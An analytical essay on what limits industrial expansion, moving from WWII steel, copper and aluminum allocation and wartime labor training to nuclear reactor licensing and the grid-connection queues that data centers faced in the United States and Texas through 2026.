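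Each B-17 bomber took about 10 tons of aluminum, and the aluminum industry had been slow to expand. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) notes that critics had blamed the producer Alcoa for adding too little capacity up to 1941. Alcoa built new plants once the government's Defense Plant Corporation offered it good profits at little risk, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. As with the toolmakers, much of the delay came from the question of who would pay if demand collapsed.

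New factories also used metal that existing ones needed. In September 1942 Robert Nathan, the Planning Committee's chairman, and Fred Searls, a member, agreed that unnecessary construction was the biggest waste of economic resources at the time. Gropman cites the historian Alan Milward's complaint that the government had helped build entire factories that could never have obtained enough raw materials to run as planned. Under the minimum rule, an extra factory had a shadow price of zero by then, but building it used steel, which had a positive shadow price.

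### Priority inflation

At first the government allocated scarce metal through priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier had to fill first. The ratings were A, B and C, each with ten grades, so a mill had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain that this broke down because an official could avoid blame for a late contract by rating every contract A-1. Main contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they too tended to choose A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten new grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added ratings above those, up to AAA.

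A rating sets an order's place in the queue but doesn't limit the queue's length. Suppose a mill rolls 100 tons of steel a month and has orders for 60 tons rated A-1 and 80 tons rated lower. The A-1 customers get all their steel, as the government intended. If officials upgrade orders until 130 tons are rated A-1, the mill must leave 30 tons of top-rated orders unfilled, and it can't use the ratings to decide which ones. A new, higher grade solves the problem only until officials have given it to more than 100 tons of orders.

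Manufacturers responded by hoarding. A factory can stop for lack of a single material, so a manager who can't tell which one will be late has good reason to stock up on all of them, which leaves less for everyone else. In September 1942 C. W. Chambers, who had studied inventories for the Planning Committee, reported that they had grown faster since 1939 than sales justified. He blamed the reliance on ratings, the armed services' misuse of those ratings, and the services' loans, which encouraged contractors to build up stocks.

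The rules already required manufacturers to keep stocks to a practicable minimum, but nobody had worked out what that minimum was for each industry. The government could also requisition excess stocks, but it had to negotiate the price before moving them. Hoarding also makes a shortage harder to diagnose. In 1942, some plants had metal lying unused because it was scarce.

The War Production Board first tried to replace the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its contracts and stocks, and the board decided how much of each material the manufacturer could buy. The plan covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and the board had neither the staff nor the time to run it well.

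### The feasibility dispute

No method of sharing out metal could have satisfied everyone, because the government was ordering more than the country could make. At the Planning Committee's first meeting, on February 20, 1942, Nathan presented an estimate that the United States could produce $40 billion worth of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. The plans for 1942 had come to $35 billion in December, including the needs of an enlarged army, but bigger programs for ships, factories and aid to allies had since raised them to $47 billion. Donald Nelson, who led the War Production Board, decided that industry should try to meet the $47 billion target anyway.

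By October the committee was more worried about 1943. The objectives for that year had reached $97 billion, including work left over from 1942. Simon Kuznets, the economist who ran the committee's research section, proposed reducing them to $75 billion. That was still 25% more than the committee's February estimate, so the planners were unsure how much the country could produce.

Kuznets's cut would have fallen very unevenly if the government had protected aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies. Those programs accounted for $49 billion, which would have left $26 billion for everything else, including equipment for the ground army. The unprotected programs then stood at about $48 billion, so an overall cut of less than a quarter would have reduced them by nearly half.

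Metal supplies implied a similar ceiling. Stacy May, the board's director of statistics, reported that copper was 26% short of what the program required and aluminum 14% short. If every part of the program had needed the same amount of copper per dollar, the supply would have covered about $72 billion of the $97 billion. This is close to Kuznets's figure partly by luck, since ammunition needs far more copper per dollar than a cargo ship does. Thomas Blaisdell, another committee member, warned that annual totals made the position look better than it was, because some of the new supply would arrive late in the year.

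The main opponent of the cuts was Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization. According to a popular account by HistoryNet, he was furious when he received the economists' report in September, and the two sides fought over it for about two weeks. But Somervell had already admitted that the 1942 program would probably finish three months late. Kuznets pointed out that the board could schedule a three-month delay for 1943 too, which would work as well as a formal cut and might meet less opposition.

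On October 13 the War Production Board resolved to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff that industry could not carry out the program. The board cited shortages of copper, alloy steel, aluminum and the equipment for forging and extruding aluminum. HistoryNet describes a compromise in which the military accepted that its goals should not far exceed industry's maximum output.

American munitions output was $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943, measured at 1943 costs. These figures exclude construction, so they can't be directly compared with the planners' totals. Still, reaching $97 billion in 1943 would have required more than $40 billion of construction, which is hard to believe. The outcome therefore supports Kuznets, but only imperfectly, because the military had by then agreed to lower its goals.

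Nelson's side could also be too cautious. Gropman notes that Nelson doubted whether industry could properly supply armed forces of 10.8 million people. The forces grew to more than 11.8 million, and industry supplied them well.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, had done most to design. The plan replaced a place in the queue with a ration of actual metal. It covered only steel, copper and aluminum, and worked as follows:

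1. Manufacturers drew up bills of materials, which listed how much of each metal went into one unit of a product. Subcontractors passed theirs up to the main contractor, which added its own and sent the total to the government agency that was buying the product.
2. Each of these "claimant agencies", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, told the board how much of each metal it needed for the coming quarter.
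3. The board's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. The agency adjusted its programs to fit the allotment and divided the metal among its main contractors.
5. Each main contractor kept enough to cover its own orders from the mills and passed the rest to its subcontractors. Every allotment carried a number, which worked as a ration ticket.
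6. The mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Firms that sold standard parts to many kinds of customers applied directly to the board because no single agency was responsible for them. The three metals were divided into more than 50 separate rations, including 13 for carbon steel and 21 for aluminum, because a factory that needs tubes can't use plates.

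Priority ratings did not affect deliveries under the plan. Gropman explains that once the board had approved a program and allotted metal to it, that program had the same claim on the mills as any other. The agencies therefore had to decide what to give up, instead of leaving the hard choices to mills that could not judge military needs. The plan also reduced demand for things it did not ration. An agency with less steel than it wanted would order fewer tanks, and would therefore need fewer tank engines and less skilled labor.

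Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan, which many people call a triumph of central planning, was closer to a retreat from it. Under the earlier Production Requirements Plan, central planners had tried to decide what each manufacturer could buy. Agencies and contractors made most of those decisions under the new plan.

The plan was slow to start. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account (1943), it went into partial operation on April 1, 1943, and full operation on July 1, by which time the number of claimant agencies was growing from seven to fourteen. Eberstadt's files on the plan are almost entirely about staffing, because few people with experience controlling materials were willing to move to Washington. Nelson fired Eberstadt in February, before the plan began.

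The board's figures for the last quarter of 1943 show what happened to the rations:

| Metal | Agencies requested | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel, million tons | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel, million tons | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper, million pounds | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys, million pounds | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
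| Aluminum, million pounds | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills were likely to make, partly because they expected the board to cut their requests. The board then allotted slightly more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. But the agencies did not pass on everything they received, and contractors apparently ordered less than their allotments allowed. Some requests had been too high from the start, some programs had shrunk, and some firms had found metal elsewhere. Unless they were hoarding, agencies and contractors would not have left so much of their allotments unused if metal had still been very scarce.

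### When metal stopped being the limit

The journalist Eliot Janeway, in an influential 1951 history, credited the plan with nearly doubling munitions output between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this against monthly figures and found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Using statistical tests, they also found that output growth for most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or in 1944. Ammunition was the only category in which growth sped up again between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan's trial period.

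Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October 1943 and steel in March 1944. Production then fell because customers were ordering less, even though the mills could have made more.

This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the rise in output, but weaker evidence about whether it put metal to better use. Munitions output per ton of steel rose a little faster for a while after the plan began, but it had already been rising and had made similar jumps before. In aircraft, the plan was barely tested at first, because the office that allocated aluminum shapes kept what one history called a "double set of books" for about two quarters, overstating its needs so that it never had to cut planned production.

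The dispute of October 1942 may have done more to ease the metal shortage than the plan that came out of it. If the military cut its orders over the following months, the shortage would have eased before rationing under the plan began. The monthly output figures can't separate this effect from that of new mills opening.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the munitions buildup to the California gold rush of 1849. Once the government offered good prices for munitions and paid for the factories, companies and workers rushed in, and the delay before weapons appeared was the time it took to build the plants. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942. The comparison explains well why supply grew, but it is less useful for deciding who should have had the copper in 1942, because prices were fixed and the most urgent user could not outbid the others.

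In shipbuilding too, propulsion machinery and the skill of workers and managers became more important limits than steel in 1944, according to Frederic Lane, the historian of the Maritime Commission's shipyards.

### Why hiring does not add output at once

Airframe makers employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, when another 339,000 were building aircraft engines. At most one in sixteen of the airframe workers in 1943 could have been working in the industry in 1940. Every other war industry was hiring at the same time, and the armed forces kept drafting workers the factories had just trained.

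New workers reduce the output of experienced ones before they add much of their own. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that in 1942 experienced aircraft workers spent considerable time training recruits, which lowered output per worker. In late 1950, Warner & Swasey hired nearly 1,000 people but had only about 600 production workers to train them. Its manufacturing vice president told the Senate Select Committee on Small Business that overall efficiency fell in the ratio of 90 to 57.

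If efficiency here means output per worker, and all the recruits went into production, the company's output grew by only about 69% while its workforce grew by 167%, from 600 to 1,600. Each recruit therefore added roughly two-fifths as much output as an experienced worker had been producing, after accounting for the time that experienced workers lost.

Many recruits also left. Bullard, the maker of vertical turret lathes, hired 2,871 people in the 14 months to February 1952 and lost 1,473. It had to hire about two people for each worker it added, and the time it spent training those who left was wasted.

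Training can cap an industry's growth rate, just as toolmakers' need for their own machines did. Suppose each experienced worker can train one recruit at a time, and a recruit takes a year to become experienced. The skilled workforce can then at most double each year, whatever the industry pays. If half the recruits leave before they finish, the workforce can grow by only 50% a year. An employer can raise that rate by keeping more recruits or shortening the training. If recruits need to learn only one simple task and can do so in three months, each trainer can teach four people a year instead of one.

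### Redesigning the work

Aircraft makers took this second route. Before the war, workers had assembled planes in one place, largely by hand, from drawings that left out details such as tolerances because skilled workers could fill them in. The new workforce lacked the experience to do this. Women eventually made up about 40% of it, and up to 90% in some plants. Like most of the new men, they had never worked in an aircraft factory.

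Engineers broke the work into simple steps and relaxed tolerances where they safely could. They mounted parts on rotating frames so that workers could turn them easily. They also hung rivet guns from counterweights, which let one person do a riveting job that had taken two. These changes helped experienced workers as well as recruits work faster.

In 1941 Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labor to assemble a B-17. By 1944 it needed fewer than 20,000, so the same workforce could assemble seven times as many. Part of the drop was probably work that had moved elsewhere. Across the industry, subcontractors and licensees made about half of all aircraft by weight during the war, up from about a tenth in 1940. Planes also went from the factory to "modification centers" to receive the latest design changes. Workers there did between a quarter and a half of all the labor that went into military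 aircraft, and in one case they spent 8,000 hours modifying a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build. The 1941 figure was also high because manufacturers were still learning how to make aircraft in quantity. Even so, the real saving was probably very large.

Redesigning the work took time, even for a company as experienced in mass production as Ford. Ford built its Willow Run plant to mass-produce the B-24 bomber, but it found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the plane and that many of them contradicted one another. It replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. Mass production also works best when the design stays fixed, but the military kept changing its planes to correct faults and keep up with the enemy.

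For two years Willow Run produced almost nothing, and the government considered taking it over. The plant eventually built B-24s in large numbers with very little labor per plane, but by then the Army wanted the larger B-29. Many established aircraft makers had reached volume production sooner. Willow Run had a huge building and an experienced owner, but for those two years it mainly lacked a working method for building the plane, which hiring more assembly workers would not have provided.

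### Electricians and chip-plant technicians

Building a data center takes many electricians, pipefitters and other skilled workers, but running one takes relatively few people, so a labor shortage mainly delays construction. A chip plant needs specialists to install its equipment and then technicians to maintain it for as long as the plant runs, so a shortage there could limit output for years.

Electricians are harder to train quickly than riveters were. An American apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, and many states limit how many apprentices can work under each qualified electrician. Someone who starts in 2026 will qualify around 2030 or 2031. Until then, most of the extra skilled labor for data centers has to come from longer hours or from electricians hired away from housing, offices and other projects. Contractors can also move work into factories, where less specialized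 workers assemble electrical rooms and pipework in sections, but qualified people still have to connect the sections on site.

Data centers can draw skilled workers from other work more easily than wartime aircraft makers could, because the aircraft makers were competing with industries that were expanding just as fast. Data-center owners also have a strong reason to pay more, since each week that a building full of accelerators stays switched off for lack of an electrical crew costs far more than the crew's normal wages. A serious shortage of electricians should therefore first cause a jump in their pay at data-center sites relative to other sites nearby. A general rise in construction wages would be much weaker evidence of a shortage.

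Job vacancies are a less reliable sign of a labor shortage, because several contractors bidding for one project may each advertise for the crew that only the winner will need. The most direct evidence would be delivered equipment sitting idle at a site that already has power because nobody is available to connect it.

Trade associations commonly start from a forecast of construction spending, estimate how many workers that much building would require, and compare that with the number expected to be available. Their estimates are stated requirements, like the claimant agencies' requests for steel, and their members would benefit from more public money for training. The estimates also tend to assume that each building will need as much labor as it does now, which is reasonable for next year's projects but doubtful over five years or more.

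Employers' explanations for delays call for the same caution. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install chipmaking equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions disputed TSMC's claim of a shortage. The fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date, so any shortage of installers delayed the plant by much less than TSMC had expected.

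## Permits and grid connections

A company can have all the metal and workers it needs and still have to stop because it lacks a permit. Under the minimum rule a permit is an input like any other, since a reactor needs a license as well as fuel to produce electricity. The number of permits an agency issues each year depends on its rules and staff. If it has 40 reviewers and each application takes four reviewer-years, it can decide ten applications a year. Hiring and training more reviewers raises that number slowly, while a rule that halves the work per application doubles it almost at once. A court, governor or legislature can also halt permitting in a day.

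A company can't buy a permit as directly as it can buy metal, because agencies don't sell permits to the highest bidder. But a permit often stays with a site for as long as the site operates, so a company in a hurry can sometimes buy a site that already has one.

### Reactor licenses, 1967–1984

In the early 1970s, American utilities ordered nuclear reactors much faster than the government licensed them, and within a few years the orders had stopped. A utility needed a construction permit before it started building and an operating license before it loaded fuel, and opponents could contest both at public hearings. The Atomic Energy Commission ran this process until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over. The counts below come from the US Energy Information Administration.

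| Year | Reactors ordered | Construction permits issued | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 29 | 14 | 0 |
| 1970 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 8 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |

Utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered since the 1950s, including all 41 ordered from 1974 to 1978. The reactors they finished took longer and longer. A construction permit took roughly a year to get in the mid-1960s and two to three years a decade later. Reactors that opened in the early 1970s had usually taken five or six years to build, while many that opened in the mid-1980s had taken ten to twelve.

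The clearest case of licensing holding up construction followed a court ruling about Calvert Cliffs, a two-reactor plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Since January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act had required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission applied the law narrowly, letting its licensing boards ignore environmental questions that nobody raised at a hearing and accept another agency's word that a plant met water-quality standards. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission itself had to weigh environmental harm against benefits for every plant, including those it had already allowed utilities to start building.

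The Commission rewrote its rules within weeks instead of appealing, but it then had to prepare environmental statements for dozens of plants at once. It had issued all four of its 1971 construction permits before the ruling, and it issued most of its eight 1972 permits late in the year. It caught up by issuing 14 in 1973 and 23 in 1974. A change in the rules had cut the number of new permits to almost nothing for more than a year, with no change in the supply of steel, workers or reactors.

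Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 42 in 1973, during the licensing stoppage, so they evidently expected licensing to recover. Orders collapsed just after it recovered, and utilities abandoned some forty projects that already had construction permits, which suggests that permits were not the limiting input.

Slower growth in demand explains the reactor cancellations better than licensing does. Americans' use of electricity had grown about 7% a year for decades, a rate that doubles it in ten years. Growth stalled in 1974, after the oil shock, and use rose by only about a quarter between 1973 and 1983. A utility that had planned for a doubling therefore needed about a quarter of the extra capacity it expected. In these years utilities also cancelled coal plants, which needed no reactor license.

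Interest rates rose too, and they did more damage the longer a plant took. Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion before interest, the utility borrows the money in equal amounts at the end of each year, and it repays nothing until the plant opens. The total cost is then:

| Construction time | 8% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.22 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 12 years | $1.58 billion | $2.01 billion |

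The higher rate alone adds $130 million, and the longer construction alone adds $360 million. Together they add $790 million, which is about $300 million more than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody can attribute that extra $300 million to the lenders alone or to the cause of the delay alone.

Licensing was only one cause of the long construction times. Manufacturers had increased the size of reactors quickly, and utilities often started building before engineers had finished the drawings. Regulators also changed safety requirements during construction, especially after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Crews had to tear out finished work or wait for new drawings and parts. In a 2020 study of American reactor costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside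 the standard reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labor.

Defenders of the licensing explanation are partly right that safety rules caused many of these design changes, and that utilities gave up because they could no longer predict what a reactor would cost. But that argument concerns what regulators required rather than how many permits they issued. A bigger licensing staff would not have helped a utility whose approved design had become out of date. Orders also collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, so the rules that followed the accident can only help explain the later cancellations.

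Lack of permission clearly kept a few nuclear plants from operating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no full-power operating licenses for more than a year after Three Mile Island. On Long Island, the Shoreham reactor was essentially complete by the mid-1980s, but the county and state refused to take part in the evacuation plan that federal regulators required, and its owner agreed to close it without ever running it commercially. For the industry as a whole, though, licensing was probably the limiting input only from mid-1971 to late 1972 and again for about a year from March 1979. From 1974 on, weak demand and high borrowing costs did more than licensing to stop new orders.

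### How an interconnection queue works

A new power plant of any kind also needs permission to connect to the grid. In the United States the process usually goes as follows:

1. The developer applies to the grid operator or local utility, pays a deposit and enters the queue.
2. Engineers simulate the grid with the new plant connected and look for lines and transformers that it would overload.
3. They list the upgrades that would prevent this and tell the developer what it would have to pay.
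4. The developer signs an interconnection agreement and waits for the utility to build the upgrades, or it withdraws.
5. If it withdraws, engineers may have to restudy the projects behind it, because their earlier results assumed that the plant would be there.

One plant's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw. Suppose three plants of 100 megawatts each apply to connect to a line with 100 megawatts to spare. Plant A takes the spare capacity. Plant B needs a $40 million upgrade that adds 200 megawatts, which leaves enough for plant C to connect without paying for an upgrade. If B withdraws, engineers have to study C again, and C now has to pay the $40 million. C may then withdraw too, which would make the study of the next plant wrong as well.

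*Queued Up* (Seel 2025) traces this process to 2003, when the grid had fewer and larger power plants. In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, adopted reforms that made most operators study projects in groups. In a group study, B and C would split the $40 million, so C would know from the start that it might have to pay something. But if B withdrew, C's bill would still double.

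Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published its newest count on July 1, 2026, and the American Public Power Association summarized it. At the end of 2025, power plants and storage projects with a combined capacity of 2,061 gigawatts were waiting to connect:

| Type | Waiting at end of 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 GW | −19% |
| Storage | 749 GW | −16% |
| Natural gas | 253 GW | +86% |
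| Wind | 220 GW | −19% |
| All types | 2,061 GW | −10% |

The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. It shrank mainly because developers withdrew projects, including more than 750 gigawatts in 2025 alone. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* (2026) links the withdrawals partly to that year's changes in tax law and partly to large groups of projects reaching the point where they had to commit money or leave. A shorter queue is therefore weak evidence of faster approval. The rise in signed agreements is better evidence. The grid operators in California and Texas each signed agreements for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025.

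The median project that signed a grid connection agreement in 2025 had still waited well over three years after applying. The median time from application to commercial operation was more than five years in the regions with data. An earlier Berkeley Lab analysis, described in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*, found that completing studies and agreements took an average of 33 months in 2010 and 56 months in 2023.

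Only 13% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and 75% had been withdrawn. At the same rate, the 2,061 gigawatts now waiting would yield about 270 gigawatts of working plants. More than 40% of capacity has historically dropped out even after an agreement was signed, so the 536 gigawatts with a draft or signed agreement would yield at most about 320 gigawatts.

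We can't tell from these rates how many plants the queue prevented. A developer also needs land, local permits, equipment, financing and a customer for the power, and any of these can fall through. Some developers apply early to hold a place in line for a project they may never build. The queue delays the plants that get built, but many of the withdrawn projects would probably have failed anyway.

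### Large users of power

A data center takes power from the grid, so it needs local wires that can carry the power and enough power plants in the region to supply it. A new line or transformer can add enough local capacity, but the region may still have too few power plants.

PJM, the largest American grid operator, runs the grid in an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. The December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, fell 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). The price reached the highest level the rules allowed, so it couldn't rise further to reflect the severity of the shortage. Even a data center with an adequate grid connection in PJM could add to a shortage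 of generation.

Federal rules for large users were still unsettled in late 2026. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the interstate grid (POWER, *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*, 2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC responded by telling each regional operator under its authority to show that its rules dealt adequately with large users or to propose changes (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). Sorg and Paullin judged that this stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted (*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026).

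PJM had proposed to cut power to large users without new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A developer in PJM therefore faced rules that might change again before its data center opened.

Most of Texas is on a separate grid, largely outside FERC's authority. Its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had by far the larger reported queue. Large users were asking to connect 63 gigawatts of demand at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By July 2026 the total was 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. ERCOT's record demand, set that month, was 91 gigawatts.

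Most of these requests had barely started. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the stages they had reached by April 2026:

| Stage | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Met ERCOT's study requirements | 22 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

Only about 1% of the total in the queue was drawing power, and 72% had not reached ERCOT's engineers. Anyone who treated the total as a backlog of firm orders would greatly overestimate both future demand and how much work the queue was delaying.

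### Duplicate requests

Much of the total may be duplicate requests for the same data centers. Suppose ten AI companies each want one site of 1 gigawatt. Each company asks three developers for offers, and each developer applies for a connection in two places in case one falls through. The queue then holds 60 gigawatts of requests for 10 gigawatts of data centers, even though no developer has lied or filed more than one extra application.

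A long queue gives developers more reason to apply early and in several places, because they expect to wait for years. The extra requests make the queue even longer. The wartime priority ratings for steel broke down in a similar way.

Texas has tried to discourage spare connection requests. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The rule would not require a developer to disclose a second request in Ohio, nor would it reveal that three developers are competing for the same customer.

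Applicants for ERCOT's new study process also have to commit $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1-gigawatt site. That is a lot for a speculator but very little for a company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data center. The refund for withdrawing matters more. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules that would return only 20% of what is left after the developer pays the utility's costs. If those costs were zero, dropping two spare 1-gigawatt requests would cost $80 million. Developers objected, and regulators may raise the refund, which would clear the queue faster now but make duplicate requests cheaper in the future.

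ERCOT is also replacing its one-by-one studies of connection requests. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that the old system, built for 40 to 50 projects, was struggling with 225 new requests. Engineers kept having to redo finished studies as conditions changed, according to GovTech. In June 2026 ERCOT won approval for a combined study called Batch Zero, which would divide available transmission capacity among projects that met requirements such as control of the land and a financial commitment.

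Weber (2026) reports in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* that, after the tests, ERCOT excluded 373 large users requesting more than 300 gigawatts and provisionally admitted 362 requesting 191.8 gigawatts. The admitted requests still added up to twice the record demand of the whole Texas grid, so the tests probably let through many projects that nobody will build at full size.

### The Texas pause of August 2026

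On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before letting any more proceed. The audit covers their tax breaks, owners, water use, power sources and effects on neighbors, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that only 28 of 377 data-center companies replied to an earlier state survey.

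ERCOT stopped giving new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. ERCOT (2026) counted 17 sites that were due to switch on by the end of the year and had completed every other step. Their peak demand would reach 6,608 megawatts over five years, more than the combined draw of all large users operating in April. The pause held back less than that in 2026 because the sites would have increased their demand gradually.

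During the pause, factories and other large users that were not data centers or cryptocurrency mines could still connect. So could data centers of 25 to 75 megawatts, although they had to answer questions about their effects on the community. In April, 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size were waiting to connect, with requests for about 8,800 megawatts. The order also did not cover the parts of Texas outside ERCOT, such as El Paso, or sites with no grid connection. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) stressed that the order was not a moratorium on development, so companies could keep building while they waited.

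Some of the lost time may be recovered later. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that ERCOT had already planned to verify the Batch Zero applicants, and the order made it do so earlier. As of August, ERCOT had not asked to postpone its April 9, 2027, deadline for the study results, though it said it might have to.

Political decisions then made the wait harder to predict. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data-center permits too. On November 3 he lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centers paused until legislators passed new laws. The environmental agency resumed work on permits later that month, after Abbott's office told it ERCOT had finished collecting the community information, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits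 for data centers*.

As of December 3, about 95% of projects had replied to the grid audit, and ERCOT planned to finish it by December 10 and present its findings to the commission on December 17. ERCOT had also asked more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, but KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six had agreed by that morning. Outsiders will therefore still find it hard to spot the duplicates. Large data centers were still waiting for permission to switch on, and Hinojosa was due to take office in January.

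New York has imposed a statewide moratorium on data centers. Towns and counties have passed their own, including St. Charles, Missouri, which adopted a one-year ban in August 2025. A local ban mostly moves a project, because a developer with several candidate sites can build at another. State bans covering the places with the most available power would be much harder to avoid. More bans are plausible given public opinion; in a June 2026 poll, 56% of Texans opposed building data centers in their communities.

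### Ways around the queue

A data center that generates all its own electricity does not need a grid connection. xAI used on-site generation to open its Colossus site in Memphis quickly. It moved into a former appliance factory and ran gas turbines beside the building while waiting for more power from the grid.

A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, because it has no outside power supply when one fails. A site that needs 300 megawatts from 50-megawatt turbines must keep six running. To do that when one breaks down while another is out for maintenance, it needs eight, a third more. Gas turbines also have long lead times, so a site that avoids the wait for a grid connection has to wait for turbines instead.

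Data centers that generate their own power may still have to wait for permits. Gas generators need air-pollution permits, and xAI drew objections in Memphis because it had started running its turbines without any. In Texas, sites off the grid were exempt from ERCOT's pause, but those that burned gas could still be delayed when Abbott froze environmental permits in September. After the freeze ended, the state issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

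Many developers want their own power plant and a grid connection as backup, so they still have to join the queue for a connection. The power company NRG, for example, plans a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant for a Texas data center. According to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026), ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has provisionally included the project in Batch Zero as one that still needs study. Although the plant would add to the state's power supply, the project must still wait for ERCOT's results.

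Data centers near a strong part of the grid may be able to connect sooner if they agree to use less power when demand is highest. Grids need enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, so they have some to spare the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American power system could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if those users cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. A data center that waited one year for a connection would lose as much running time as it would from 400 years of such cuts.

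The estimate covers generating capacity but not whether each local line could carry the power. A site behind an overloaded line might have to cut back much more often. Owners may also dislike interrupting long AI training runs, although batteries or backup generators can cover brief cutbacks.

Grid operators are starting to offer large users a connection if they accept limits on when they can draw power. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new services for data centers built beside power plants. One lets them draw grid power when it is available while the utility finishes the upgrades needed for full service, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. Texas allows large users to connect if they let ERCOT cut their demand when local lines are overloaded (American Public Power Association, 2026). It is still hard to tell how many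 users are accepting these terms.

A company can also look for a site that already has a grid connection, such as a closed factory or a retired power plant. It can start sooner there, provided it does not need much more power than the previous user. Some AI companies have leased sites from cryptocurrency miners for this reason. But the number of such sites is limited, and companies take the best ones first.

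Putting a data center beside an operating power plant is quicker than building a new plant, but it may divert electricity from existing customers. In November 2024 FERC refused to let an Amazon data center next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania raise its direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts. The plant's owner later agreed to supply Amazon through the grid instead. Texas now requires state approval for new large users to take power directly from plants registered with ERCOT before September 2025. If a data center takes power that other customers were using, the region still has to build a replacement plant, which has to join the generator queue.

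## Large transformers, heavy forgings and gas turbines

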